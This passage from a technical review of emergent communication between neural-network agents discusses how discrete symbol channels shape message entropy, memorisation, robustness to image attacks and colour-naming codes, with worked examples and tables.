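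A code can reach this bound without sending the missing bits themselves. With k = 5, the sender could compare the first three bits with the last three and report whether the bits in each pair differ. The receiver knows the last three, so it can work out the first three. This code also uses eight symbols and 3 bits.

### What the agents sent

Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents with Gumbel-Softmax, with REINFORCE, and with a hybrid called the stochastic computation graph method. Under REINFORCE, the reward depended on getting all eight bits right. The hybrid trains the sender much as REINFORCE does but trains the receiver with ordinary gradients. After training, the sender always emitted its most probable symbol, which makes it deterministic, as the bound assumes.

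With all three methods, the entropy rose with every extra bit hidden from the receiver and stayed close to the bound of 8 − k, as long as the receiver lacked at least one bit. The sender always saw all eight bits. Vocabularies of 256 or 4,096 symbols gave much the same results. When agents could send sequences of symbols, the pattern held, but the entropy followed the bound less closely as the number of possible messages grew.

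REINFORCE and the hybrid method also needed a small bonus for randomness in the sender's output. Kharitonov and colleagues see this bonus as working against low entropy, and found that entropy generally stayed near the bound even when the bonus was large. But the bonus may contribute to this result. It rewards the sender for choosing randomly among symbols for a given number, and the sender can only be very random if different numbers share symbols. If it picks evenly among 128 of the 1,024 symbols for each number, that uses 7 of the 10 available bits and leaves at most 3 for telling numbers apart.

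In the successful runs that Kharitonov and colleagues plotted, entropy that was above the bound before training fell towards it, and entropy that was below rose to the bound or slightly past it. Some agents therefore started with a richer code than they needed and gave it up, so a failure to discover richer codes can't be the only reason agents send so little extra information.

The exception is k = 8, where the receiver already has the whole number, so the bound is zero and the sender could use the same symbol every time. The messages still carried a good deal of information about the number. When Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled them, so that the receiver got messages meant for other numbers, its accuracy barely changed. This is positive signalling without positive listening, in the terms of *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). So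 a symbol channel pushes the sender to send less only when the receiver depends on the messages.

This fits the explanation Kharitonov and colleagues favour, that larger codes are harder to coordinate. Each symbol has its own axis, so learning what one symbol means doesn't help the receiver learn another. With k = 5, each symbol turns up in one round out of eight if the agents use eight symbols, but in only one out of 256 if they use 256, and the receiver then has 32 times as many meanings to learn.

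### Runs that failed

These figures cover only runs in which the agents learned the game, with a training accuracy above 99%. More than half of the runs with Gumbel-Softmax and the hybrid method succeeded, but only about 20% of those with REINFORCE did. REINFORCE's rate is low partly because some of the settings tried included a large randomness bonus, which tends to prevent success.

A successful code cannot be much below the bound, so the finding is that successful codes were, on average, not far above it. Selection could produce this result. If codes with higher entropy are harder to learn, runs that started with them would fail more often, and the successful runs would have low entropy even if no agents had reduced theirs. The plotted runs are evidence against selection as the whole explanation, because entropy fell within single runs, and some failed runs had higher entropy than successful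 ones while others had lower. But Kharitonov and colleagues plotted only one successful and one failed run for each number of hidden bits, and none with REINFORCE. Training also stopped once accuracy reached 99%, so it is unclear whether the entropy would have changed further.

Codes can also come to carry too little information for the task. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) trains agents to use Gumbel-Softmax symbols to describe the physics of objects in videos. To keep the vocabulary from collapsing, the training program rewards variety whenever the entropy at some position in the message falls below a tenth of its maximum.

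### Later evidence on entropy and temperature

In Guess Number, lower Gumbel-Softmax temperatures consistently led to lower message entropy. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, found the same trend in four other environments, with 600 runs in each at temperatures from 0.1 to 10. The rank correlations between temperature and entropy ranged from 0.49 to 0.68.

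In one of Boldt and Mortensen's environments, every round ended with a reward of 1 whatever the agents did. There was nothing to coordinate, yet entropy still fell with longer training. They model this as self-reinforcement, in which all words start out equally likely and each use of a word makes it more likely to be used again, until a few dominate. A fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence that agents have adapted to a task. But self-reinforcement does not explain why entropy in Guess Number tracked the number of hidden bits, or why it rose in runs that started below the bound.

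More recent work by Boldt and Mortensen (2025), *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, supports the earlier result indirectly. They ran more than a thousand versions of a signalling game with imposed symbols, trained the agents with Gumbel-Softmax, and scored each code by how well a language model trained on its messages went on to learn human languages. For a given score, the agents' codes had close to the lowest entropy observed, which was often not true of artificial languages generated by fixed rules. The agents were not trained on either the score or entropy. The support is indirect because the comparison is between entropy and usefulness for language models, whereas Guess Number has an exact minimum entropy. Boldt and Mortensen also acknowledge that they found correlations but have no theoretical model, and they did not test REINFORCE.

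### Two digits, and up to 100 classes

The second game of Kharitonov and colleagues is closer to the example with four rooms, because the sender sees far more than the receiver needs. The sender gets an image of two handwritten digits side by side, and the receiver, which sees only the message, must name the image's class. The game is played with 2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100 classes. The class is the remainder when the two-digit number is divided by the number of classes, so with ten classes an image of 37 belongs to class 7 and the left digit doesn't matter. With n equally common classes, the messages need an entropy of at least log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. The 1,024 available symbols could carry up to 10 bits.

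Only Gumbel-Softmax trained reliably in this game, with about 80% of runs succeeding. The entropy again tended to stay close to the minimum, and was closer at lower temperatures. The sender apparently did most of the classifying itself, although it could have sent a detailed description and let the receiver classify it. To test whether a weak receiver had forced this, Kharitonov and colleagues gave the receiver two more hidden layers. The entropy remained near the minimum, although it was slightly higher for three of the seven class counts.

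They suggest that the same economy explains why the symbols in Bouchacourt and Baroni's photograph game did not name kinds of object. Naming one of 500 kinds takes about 9 bits, while comparing, say, the brightness of two photographs takes far fewer. Human colour and kinship terms show a similar economy. Most languages distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers, but few have separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

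### Memorising false labels

If a discrete channel limits what agents send, it might also limit what they can memorise. To test this, Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images in the game with ten classes. With no rule to learn, agents could exceed 10% training accuracy only by memorising individual images. The researchers compared the symbol channel with two continuous ones. The linear channel passed the sender's output straight to the receiver, and the softmax channel applied a softmax first, without adding noise.

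| Channel in training | Training accuracy on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Linear | Almost 100% within 150 passes through the data |
| Softmax, no noise | Almost 100% within 150 passes |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 10 | 80% within 200 passes |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | Well below 20% after 200 passes |

When only half the labels were false, all the agents first learned the true ones and classified about 97% of new images correctly. With further training, agents using the first three channels also memorised the false labels and became less accurate on new images, but accuracy stayed high at temperature 1.

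The softmax channel, which has no noise, behaved the same at temperatures 1 and 10, but with noise the temperature made a large difference. The Gumbel-Softmax formula may explain why. Suppose there are only two symbols, and the sender sets the gap between their scores. The difference between the two Gumbel numbers typically shifts this gap by about 1.8 in either direction. The table gives the resulting range for the first symbol's entry in the message.

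| Gap set by the sender | Temperature 10 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.9997 to 1.0000 |
| 20 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 1.0000 |

At temperature 10, the receiver can tell all three gaps apart, so the sender can transmit graded values through a channel meant for symbols. At temperature 1, any gap large enough to overcome the noise produces a practically one-hot vector, so gaps of 10 and 20 look the same to the receiver. Noise and a function with flat ends also separated the messages in DIAL. This account is an inference, because Kharitonov and colleagues did not examine the vectors that agents sent during training.

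Even random labels need only 3.3 bits per image, so the symbol channel was wide enough to transmit them, but it seems to have prevented the two networks from sharing the work of memorising them. The receiver can help to find an image's label only if a detailed description of the image gets through the channel. Otherwise the sender has to find the label alone. Kharitonov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a layer of 400 units either just before the channel or just after it. They predicted that the layer's position would matter little at a high temperature, but that at a low temperature the layer would help with memorising only if it came before the channel, and the training curves matched these predictions.

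### Attacks on the images

They also tested agents with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the receiver's error. Agents trained at lower temperatures lost less accuracy. Those trained at 0.1 were the most robust, and did better than agents with either continuous channel. The noise in Gumbel-Softmax could have protected them by distorting the attacker's gradients, so Kharitonov and colleagues repeated the attack with a noiseless softmax at the same temperature and got virtually the same result. They conclude that the protection comes from well-separated categories.

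This control removes the noise but leaves the flat parts of the softmax, where the gradient may be a poor guide to which changes would do most damage. Misleading gradients are a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker, and that attacks designed for such defences could get round them.

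A similar result undermines some of the work that led Kharitonov and colleagues to expect robustness. Earlier studies had found that networks with an explicit penalty on the information in their internal representation resist attacks. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested such networks on handwritten digits in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. The networks again looked robust under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, but an attack with 40 small steps, restarted many times from random points, reduced their accuracy to zero. This shows that a single-step attack is too weak a test, though the result does not transfer directly to symbol channels because these networks had continuous representations.

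In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) used a multi-step attack on networks that identify types of radio signal. A network that had to pass its internal representation through a codebook of 128 vectors kept about 90% accuracy, while a similar network without the codebook fell to 33%. Without an attack, they scored 99.5% and 100%, respectively. This is better evidence that imposed discreteness can help, but it comes from single classifiers, and the paper reports no test for misleading gradients. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of discreteness, because the codebook network selected its vectors partly at random and was trained with extra loss terms.

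### Robustness as a possible origin of symbols

In these experiments, discrete symbols caused agents to send less information. The designers imposed the symbols, and the more closely training approximated them, the less information agents sent. The agents could not make their channel more or less discrete. Kharitonov and colleagues write that entropy minimisation "no longer holds" when they relax the discreteness, which is somewhat stronger than their measurements support. They did not run Guess Number over the linear or the noiseless softmax channel, and measured only that entropy rises with temperature.

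Kharitonov and colleagues conjecture that discrete codes helped early speakers even when they had only a small number of concepts to express, because such codes resist overfitting and disturbance. This differs from a common account, in which human language is discrete because a finite set of units can combine into infinitely many expressions. Kharitonov and colleagues doubt that early speakers had infinitely many things to say. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, offer some support for the advantage itself. They forced the modules of a network to exchange discrete values, found that this improved generalisation, and proved that it can increase robustness to noise.

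An advantage explains why a code arose only if something selects for that advantage. In the experiment with false labels, training favoured the continuous channels, which let agents fit the labels almost perfectly, whereas the low temperature kept training accuracy down. Agents that could adjust their own temperature during this training would have had an incentive to raise it. Discreteness helped only on new images with correct labels, which were not used in training. The conjecture therefore needs a second process, which Kharitonov and colleagues did not simulate. One example would be a population in which pairs of agents inherit their temperature and reproduce according to how well they do on new cases.

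The advantage is also less general than the conjecture requires. In *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022), a sender used up to ten discrete symbols to describe objects that each had six attributes. It was trained by policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. The agents learned from 4,000 of a million possible objects and got more than 99% right in training, but a fresh receiver trained on the finished code recovered only 58% of the attributes of new objects. The channel allowed far more messages than there were objects, so it was a looser bottleneck than a single symbol. However, Rita and colleagues raised the figure to 95% without narrowing the channel, by restarting the receiver after every change to the sender and stopping the receiver's training before it overfitted.

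## Colour naming: dividing a continuous range into words

In Guess Number, the designers set how much information the agents had to communicate by choosing how many bits to hide. Colour has no such fixed amount, because hue, lightness and saturation vary smoothly. No physical boundary separates red from orange, yet human languages divide the whole range into a fairly small number of words. Several research groups have tested whether artificial agents do the same.

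Most of these experiments use materials from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. The agents receive each chip as three coordinates in CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. In all the experiments with networks described here, the designers require the finished code to consist of discrete words, but the agents determine how many words to use and which colours share one.

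### A target, a distractor and a minimum distance

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a discrimination game. The sender sees a target colour chip and sends one of 1,024 words. The receiver sees the word and two chips, the target and a distractor, and has to pick the target. The vocabulary is large enough to give each chip a different word, with almost 700 words left over.

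The distractor is always at least a minimum distance from the target. This minimum is set as a percentile of the distances between all pairs of chips, so at the 50th percentile, the target and distractor are at least as far apart as the median pair. The researchers ran the game at seven settings, from the 20th percentile to the 80th. Below the 20th, agents failed to learn, and above the 80th, no distractors were far enough away.

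The minimum distance between target and distractor limits how wide a range of colours one word can cover. If two chips at least that far apart share a word, the receiver will have to guess when one is the target and the other the distractor. The receiver can always be right if no word covers such a pair. The agents have to decide where the boundaries between words go, whereas in the game with four rooms the designers had already set the boundaries with walls. The reward doesn't favour a small vocabulary, since a separate word for every chip would also bring perfect success.

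### Complexity, accuracy and the information bottleneck

Chaabouni and colleagues compared the agents' codes with human languages using two measures from research on human colour names. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines the measures in the same way and lists applications of the same framework to tense markers, spatial demonstratives and grammatical person.

For each chip, the framework represents what the sender has in mind as a meaning M, a bell-shaped distribution centred on that chip, so similar colours also get some probability. W is the word, and U is a colour drawn from the meaning. Complexity is the mutual information I(M;W), the number of bits the word carries about the meaning. Accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits the word carries about the colour. The agents are not trained on either measure.

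A small example with four equally common colours (crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt) shows how the two can differ. Each meaning assigns probability 0.6 to its own colour, 0.3 to the similar one and 0.05 to each of the other two.

| Code | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for both reds, one for both blues | 1 | 0.53 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.07 |
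| Four words | 2 | 0.60 |

The two codes with two words are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colours is far more accurate. A four-word code is twice as complex as that one but only 0.07 bits more accurate, because the blurred meanings of crimson and scarlet overlap so much.

The information-bottleneck curve gives the highest accuracy that any code can reach at each level of complexity. To trace it, one looks for the codes that minimise

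I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

for different values of β, which sets how much accuracy counts. A word can't carry more information about the colour than about the meaning, so at β = 1 the expression can't fall below zero, and a single word for everything already achieves that. Larger values of β make additional words worthwhile. A code close to the curve is efficient, but the curve has no preferred point. One word for everything and a separate word for every chip are both efficient in this sense, so efficiency alone can't explain why a language has few colour words.

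### What the networks settled on

The networks' codes lay close to the curve, about as close as human languages do. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, also similar to the human range. A code with seven equally common words and sharp boundaries would have a complexity of 2.8 bits, and one with a separate word for each chip would have 8.4. Codes tended to be more complex when the game required finer distinctions, although no two of the seven settings differed significantly.

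To test whether the agents used few words because they needed no more, Chaabouni and colleagues generated other codes with a standard clustering algorithm, varied the number of clusters, and looked for the simplest one that always succeeded. The table compares that code with the most successful pair of networks at each setting.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Best networks: success | Best networks: complexity (bits) | Clustering, 100% success: complexity (bits) |
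|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.45% | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| 30 | 96.97% | 2.28 | 4.34 |
| 40 | 95.76% | 2.23 | 4.01 |
| 50 | 98.79% | 2.68 | 3.75 |
| 60 | 96.97% | 2.17 | 3.44 |
| 70 | 97.56% | 2.30 | 3.39 |
| 80 | 98.78% | 2.24 | 3.12 |

More complex codes would therefore have earned the networks slightly more reward. At the 50th percentile, removing the last 1.21% of errors took 1.07 more bits with the clustering code. The networks' codes did not become that complex, which suggests that something in the channel or the training limited their complexity.

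The size of the gap is less certain. The success rates come from games in which the sender always uses its most likely word, but the complexity figures are based on 25 words sampled for each chip. If a sender sometimes picks a neighbouring colour's word, its measured complexity falls while its success rate stays the same. The clustering algorithm may also have missed simpler codes that always succeed.

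### Softer words in training

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the discrete channel was the cause, because entropy in Guess Number had also stayed near the minimum. They fixed the distance at the 50th percentile and compared REINFORCE, which sends one-hot words throughout, with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1 (used for all the results above), 5 and 10.

Training with REINFORCE led to the simplest codes. With Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose with the temperature, and at a temperature of 10 the codes were also clearly less efficient, because the extra words added less accuracy than they could have. Senders with larger networks developed simpler codes, but only when the channel was discrete, perhaps because they used their extra capacity to work out which distinctions to drop.

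Comparing temperatures isolates the effect of the channel better, because switching to REINFORCE also changes the training method and adds a bonus for randomness in the sender's words. Chaabouni and colleagues think this bonus could favour complex codes, which would make the simplicity of the REINFORCE codes more striking. But the bonus could have the opposite effect, as it could in Guess Number.

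None of these conditions tested freely continuous messages. At a temperature of 10, the receiver got smooth vectors during training, but the researchers measured the code in discrete words, as in the other conditions. The experiment shows how softer training affects a vocabulary, but not what agents would do with a channel that stayed continuous.

The analysis also covers only runs with a success rate of at least 95%. Discrete training failed more often, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran REINFORCE 180 times, compared with 60 times for each temperature. They attribute the failures to a stronger pressure towards simplicity. If they are right, the excluded codes were mostly too simple, and the true effect of discreteness is larger than reported. If complex codes are just harder to learn with discrete words, excluding the failed runs exaggerated the effect.

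### Noise on the colours and noise on the words

A year earlier, *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) used a harder game, in which the receiver sees only the message and has to pick one of the 330 chips. The reward is exp(−0.001d²), where d is the CIELAB distance between the receiver's guess and the target. A perfect guess earns 1, a guess 26 units away about 0.5, and a guess 50 units away 0.08.

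In Kågebäck and colleagues' main version, the message during training is a vector of 50 positive numbers that sum to 1, with Gaussian noise added, so it can carry intermediate values. REINFORCE trains the receiver using rewards for its guesses, and the gradient passes back through the message to the sender. They write that the noise makes each message converge until almost all its weight is on one entry. They support this by citing DIAL and do not show the trained messages, so it is weak evidence for emergent discreteness. After training, they take the largest entry as the word, which makes the final code discrete whether or not the messages converged.

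They also trained agents with one-hot words from the start and compared how the two kinds of agents divided up the colours, using an index that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical divisions. With seven colour terms, the index averaged 0.59 between two runs with continuous messages, 0.55 between two with discrete messages, and 0.54 between one of each. The channel used in training evidently had little effect on where the boundaries fell. But the comparison only covers codes with the same number of terms, so it can't show whether continuous training leads to more terms, a question closer to what Chaabouni and colleagues found. Noise may also have made the continuous messages nearly discrete, as a low temperature does in Gumbel-Softmax.

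The number of terms depended strongly on noise. In most runs, Kågebäck and colleagues varied the noise on the colours that the sender saw, with variances from 1 to 512, and kept the channel noise constant at a variance of 0.1. The resulting codes had between 3 and 11 terms, with fewer at high noise. At a variance of 512, the standard deviation is 23 units in each direction, about the same as the spread of the chips in lightness, so the sender can reliably distinguish few colours. Chaabouni and colleagues describe this as an effect of channel noise, but the channel noise did not vary in these runs.

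In a separate experiment, the number of terms again fell as channel noise increased, steeply at first and then more slowly. This differs from DIAL, where noise separated the messages into two groups. Training time may also matter, because the number of terms tended to rise steadily during training. When the reward keeps improving as guesses get closer, adding a word always increases the reward a little, as with the optimal intervals for a squared loss.

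### When new agents have to learn the code

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, cast doubt on how much can be inferred from a code's closeness to the curve. They placed between 3 and 10 word prototypes at random among the chips and made each word most likely for colours near its prototype. All 800 random codes were highly efficient, and as a group they were more efficient than the human languages, but 38% did not closely resemble any language in the survey. A code can apparently get near the curve just by giving each word a compact patch of colours.

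They then looked for a process that produces codes like the human ones and tested iterated learning, in which each generation learns a code from the previous one. The words are one-hot by design. Each generation has a new sender and a new receiver and goes through four steps.

1. The sender learns from 300 pairs of colours and words produced by the previous sender.
2. The receiver learns the sender's code by playing Kågebäck's game, while the sender stays fixed.
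3. Both agents play the game and adjust their networks by REINFORCE.
4. The sender names 300 randomly drawn colours for the next generation.

With both learning and communication, the final codes were efficient, and even when 100 words were available they stayed within the human range of complexity, which Carlsson and colleagues put at 0.84 to 2.65 bits. Without communication, codes tended to become too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word for all colours. With communication but only one generation, many codes were more complex than any human language in the survey.

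The sampling in the first step helps explain why learning simplifies a code. Because the 300 colours are drawn with replacement, a new sender sees on average no more than about 60% of the chips. If all chips are equally likely, a word used for only one chip is missing from the sample 40% of the time, a word used for two chips 16% of the time, and a word used for ten chips almost never. Rare words therefore keep disappearing unless the agents reintroduce them when they communicate.

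Learning and communication together also made codes more human-like. When Carlsson and colleagues started the process from the efficient random codes that resembled no human language, the average dissimilarity to the nearest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, where 0 means identical, and efficiency improved slightly.

Communication alone led to overly complex codes here, while the pairs trained by Chaabouni and colleagues stayed in the human range without new generations. Differences between the games probably explain much of this. In Chaabouni's game, the receiver chooses between two chips that are never close together, so a coarse word is usually enough. In Kågebäck's, the receiver must find the chip from the word alone, and a more precise word earns a higher reward. The two teams also trained their agents differently, so comparing their results directly does not isolate the effect of the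 game.

### More than one listener

The number of partners also affects how the colours are grouped. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught networks English colour words from human data, then used reinforcement learning to train them in a game with a target and two distractors. The words are discrete throughout. The researchers measured each category's convexity, which is the share of colours lying between its members that also belong to it.

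After training on human data, average convexity was 0.60. It fell to 0.24 after a sender played with a single receiver, although the pair's success rate rose from 87% to 94%. A word could cover several scattered patches of colour as long as that receiver had learned them. When a sender played with 30 receivers in turn, convexity was 0.31, close to the human value of 0.32.

Senders with more receivers also used fewer words, which could make their categories more convex. But another comparison suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A sender with five receivers, trained on extra examples of rare words, used 31.4 words on average and reached a convexity of 0.30, while a sender with one receiver and no extra examples used 31.8 words and reached only 0.24. In a prototype model such as that of Jäger and colleagues, every category is convex by assumption, but these results show that trained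 agents' categories need not be.

### Training for simplicity directly

In the experiments so far, nothing in the objective penalised complexity. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, added such a penalty. Their agents maximise

λ_U · utility − λ_I · distortion − λ_C · complexity

Utility is success at the task, here choosing the target colour over a distractor. Distortion measures how far the colour the receiver reconstructs is from the one the sender saw, so low distortion means an informative message. The three weights λ set how much each term counts.

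Utility and informativeness can favour different codes. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is driving straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver has to estimate the angle as accurately as possible, the best words divide the full circle into halves.

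They developed the vector-quantised variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB) to train agents on this objective. Its main version produces a message as follows.

1. The sender's network turns the colour it sees into the centre and spread of a Gaussian cloud in a continuous space.
2. The sender draws a random point from this cloud.
3. It finds the nearest vector in a learned codebook, as in the quantised channel that Carmeli and colleagues tested.
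4. It sends that vector to the receiver.

The designers impose discreteness in the third step. The random draw in the second step makes it possible to limit complexity. Training penalises the sender for every cloud that differs from a standard one, centred on zero with a spread of 1. In one dimension, moving the centre to 1 gives a penalty of 0.72 bits, and moving it to 2 gives 2.9 bits. If two colours have centres at −1 and 1, their draws land on the wrong side of zero 16% of the time, compared with 2% for centres at −2 and 2. Making colours easier to tell apart therefore increases the penalty, and when the penalty is given more weight, the sender keeps only the distinctions whose benefit outweighs it. Another version leaves out the cloud and chooses among the codebook vectors at random, favouring those nearby.

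For colours, Tucker and colleagues set the weights on utility and informativeness to 1, trained the agents to play well, and then gradually raised the weight on complexity. The agents merged their words as this weight rose. Their codes stayed just below the information-bottleneck curve and covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages. One of the simpler codes used only five words. Similar colours, such as orange and yellow, had nearby vectors.

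| Code | Dissimilarity to human languages | Loss of efficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| One-hot words, trained for utility only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Codebook vectors, trained for utility only | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Codes on the theoretical curve | 0.18 | 0 |

The two baselines also lacked the objective's terms for informativeness and complexity, so these figures don't show that codebook vectors make better colour words than one-hot vectors. When Tucker and colleagues trained one-hot agents with all three terms, the results were similar to those of VQ-VIB. This suggests that the objective explains most of the improvement. The dissimilarity measure also favours methods that produce codes at many levels of complexity, because it compares each human language with the nearest artificial code. Training the agents with REINFORCE, which passes no gradients between them, changed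 the results little.

Tucker and colleagues show that agents can reach human-like codes if their designers penalise complexity. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be unnecessary, since repeated learning by new agents also keeps codes simple.

### Colours over a continuous channel

People, unlike the networks, have played the game with continuous signals. In *Discrete and systematic communication in a continuous signal-meaning space* (Chen, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), 25 pairs of participants described 40 hues to each other with an on-screen slide whistle, whose pitch they could vary freely. All participants first learned the same five whistles for five of the hues. They then took turns as sender and receiver, and earned larger bonuses for guesses closer to the correct hue.

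Participants' whistles clustered, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering, and nearly half of the participants had exactly five clusters. But they also used intermediate whistles for intermediate colours, forming a gradient between the whistles they had learned. Pairs did better if both partners used similar whistles for the same colour and if similar colours had similar whistles. Once the analysis controlled for these two factors, the degree of clustering no longer predicted success. Learning five whistles at the start may have caused the clusters, as Chen, Hofer and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unknown whether people would otherwise have divided the colours into discrete signals.

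## Why discrete symbols take the one-hot form, and what it costs

In most of the colour games, the agents learned what the words would mean, but the designers had already made each word a one-hot vector. Some features of this common form follow from how senders learn to choose between symbols, and others from the geometry of signals in noise, but neither is enough to put each message on a single axis.

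### Why a sender stops choosing at random

Suppose the target is at location 2 and the receiver's habits are fixed. If the sender emits A, B or C, the receiver finds the target with probability 0.2, 0.7 or 0.5. A sender that draws its symbol at random then earns on average

E[R] = 0.2 p(A) + 0.7 p(B) + 0.5 p(C)

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected reward is 0.49. No mixture can raise it above 0.7, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best probabilities are (0, 1, 0), a one-hot vector. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule: if a single action is best, the policy with the highest expected reward gives it probability 1. The rule applies to each target separately, so some deterministic sender is always optimal with a fixed receiver. The expected reward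 is also linear in the receiver's probabilities, so making first one agent and then the other deterministic need not lower it.

Training on the reward moves the sender toward a one-hot choice. If a softmax turns scores into probabilities, the expected gradient for each score is p(m) times the difference between that symbol's reward and the current average. In this example, the gradient is −0.087 for A, 0.084 for B and 0.003 for C. C's score rises slightly at first because its reward of 0.5 is above the average of 0.49, then falls once the average passes 0.5. The gradients shrink as B's probability approaches 1, so the sender gets ever closer to a one-hot choice without quite reaching it.

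Here, the sender's list of probabilities becomes one-hot. The symbol B itself could still be sent as (0, 1, 0), as (0.21, 0.34) or as a sound. The argument also assumes that the sender must pick one symbol from a list, so the signal is discrete from the start.

The argument is weaker when two symbols succeed equally often. If C also succeeded 70% of the time, so would every mixture of B and C, and the sender would have no reason to settle on either. This happens whenever the receiver responds to two symbols in the same way.

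Entropy bonuses weaken it further. Many designers add τH to the reward, where τ is the strength of the bonus and H is the entropy (in natural logarithms) of the sender's probabilities for a given input. Nachum and colleagues show that the best probabilities are then proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward for each symbol. In the example, these probabilities are as follows.

| Bonus τ | A | B | C | Average reward without the bonus |
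|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the policy converges exponentially fast with the bonus. But the policy it converges to is still partly random, and *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) points out that the bonus has to shrink to zero for the policy to become deterministic. Experimenters often make the trained sender deterministic, whatever policy it learned, by having it always emit its most probable symbol, as in Guess Number.

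The argument fails altogether if the receiver gets the probabilities themselves instead of a symbol drawn from them. Take the earlier game in which the sender sees a number x between 0 and 1 and both agents lose the squared error of the receiver's guess. If the receiver always makes its best guess, the average losses are:

| What the receiver gets | Average loss |
|---|---|
| A with probability x, otherwise B | 0.056 |
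| A if x is above ½, otherwise B | 0.021 |
| The vector (x, 1 − x) | 0 |

A sender that emits symbols does better if it is deterministic. But if the sender transmits the vector itself, the vector's fractional values carry the information, and the reward is no longer an average of the rewards for A and B. A softmax layer at the end of the sender is therefore not enough to produce one-hot messages. One example is the agents that memorised false labels almost perfectly over a noiseless softmax channel.

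### Eight messages as far apart as possible

The geometric argument starts from the fact that any two one-hot vectors are √2 apart. Subtracting the average of M one-hot vectors from each gives the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. The simplex spans M − 1 dimensions. Rescaling the centered vectors to length 1 makes the distance between any two √(2M/(M − 1)).

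For eight meanings, that distance is about 1.51, in seven dimensions. A three-bit code needs only three numbers per message. Scaled to the same vector length, its messages are the corners of a cube, (±0.58, ±0.58, ±0.58), with neighbours about 1.15 apart. The last column below assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every number and a receiver that picks the nearest message.

| Code for eight meanings, length 1 | Numbers per message | Nearest other message | Correct |
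|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 7 | 1.51 | 75% |
| One-hot vectors, not centred | 8 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Three bits | 3 | 1.15 | 67% |

The simplex and the cube have the same average squared distance between messages, 16/7. But in the cube, opposite corners are 2 apart, which is farther than necessary, and neighbours are too close.

If M equally likely messages have the same energy (squared length), M − 1 dimensions are available, and the channel adds equal Gaussian noise in every direction, the receiver is right most often when the messages form a regular simplex. *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (Mulgund, 2026) proves this conjecture, which grew out of an observation by Claude Shannon that the engineer Stephen Rice reported in 1950. *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2026) independently proves that every other arrangement is strictly worse at every noise level.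 Uncentred one-hot vectors are slightly less efficient than the simplex because part of their energy goes into the average they share. By Mulgund's formula, they need M/(M − 1) times the energy to match it, which is 14% more for eight symbols but only 0.1% more for 1,024.

One-hot vectors are therefore close to an ideal code only under narrow conditions. The messages must be equally likely, all errors must be equally bad, and the limit must apply to the length of each message vector. If only the average energy is limited, the corresponding conjecture is false. The channel must also be wide, because a simplex for 1,024 meanings needs 1,023 numbers per message, whereas ten bits would be enough to tell them apart on a noiseless channel. The channel in the Extremity Game was two numbers wide, so at most three of its ten clusters could have been equally far apart.

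### Neural collapse

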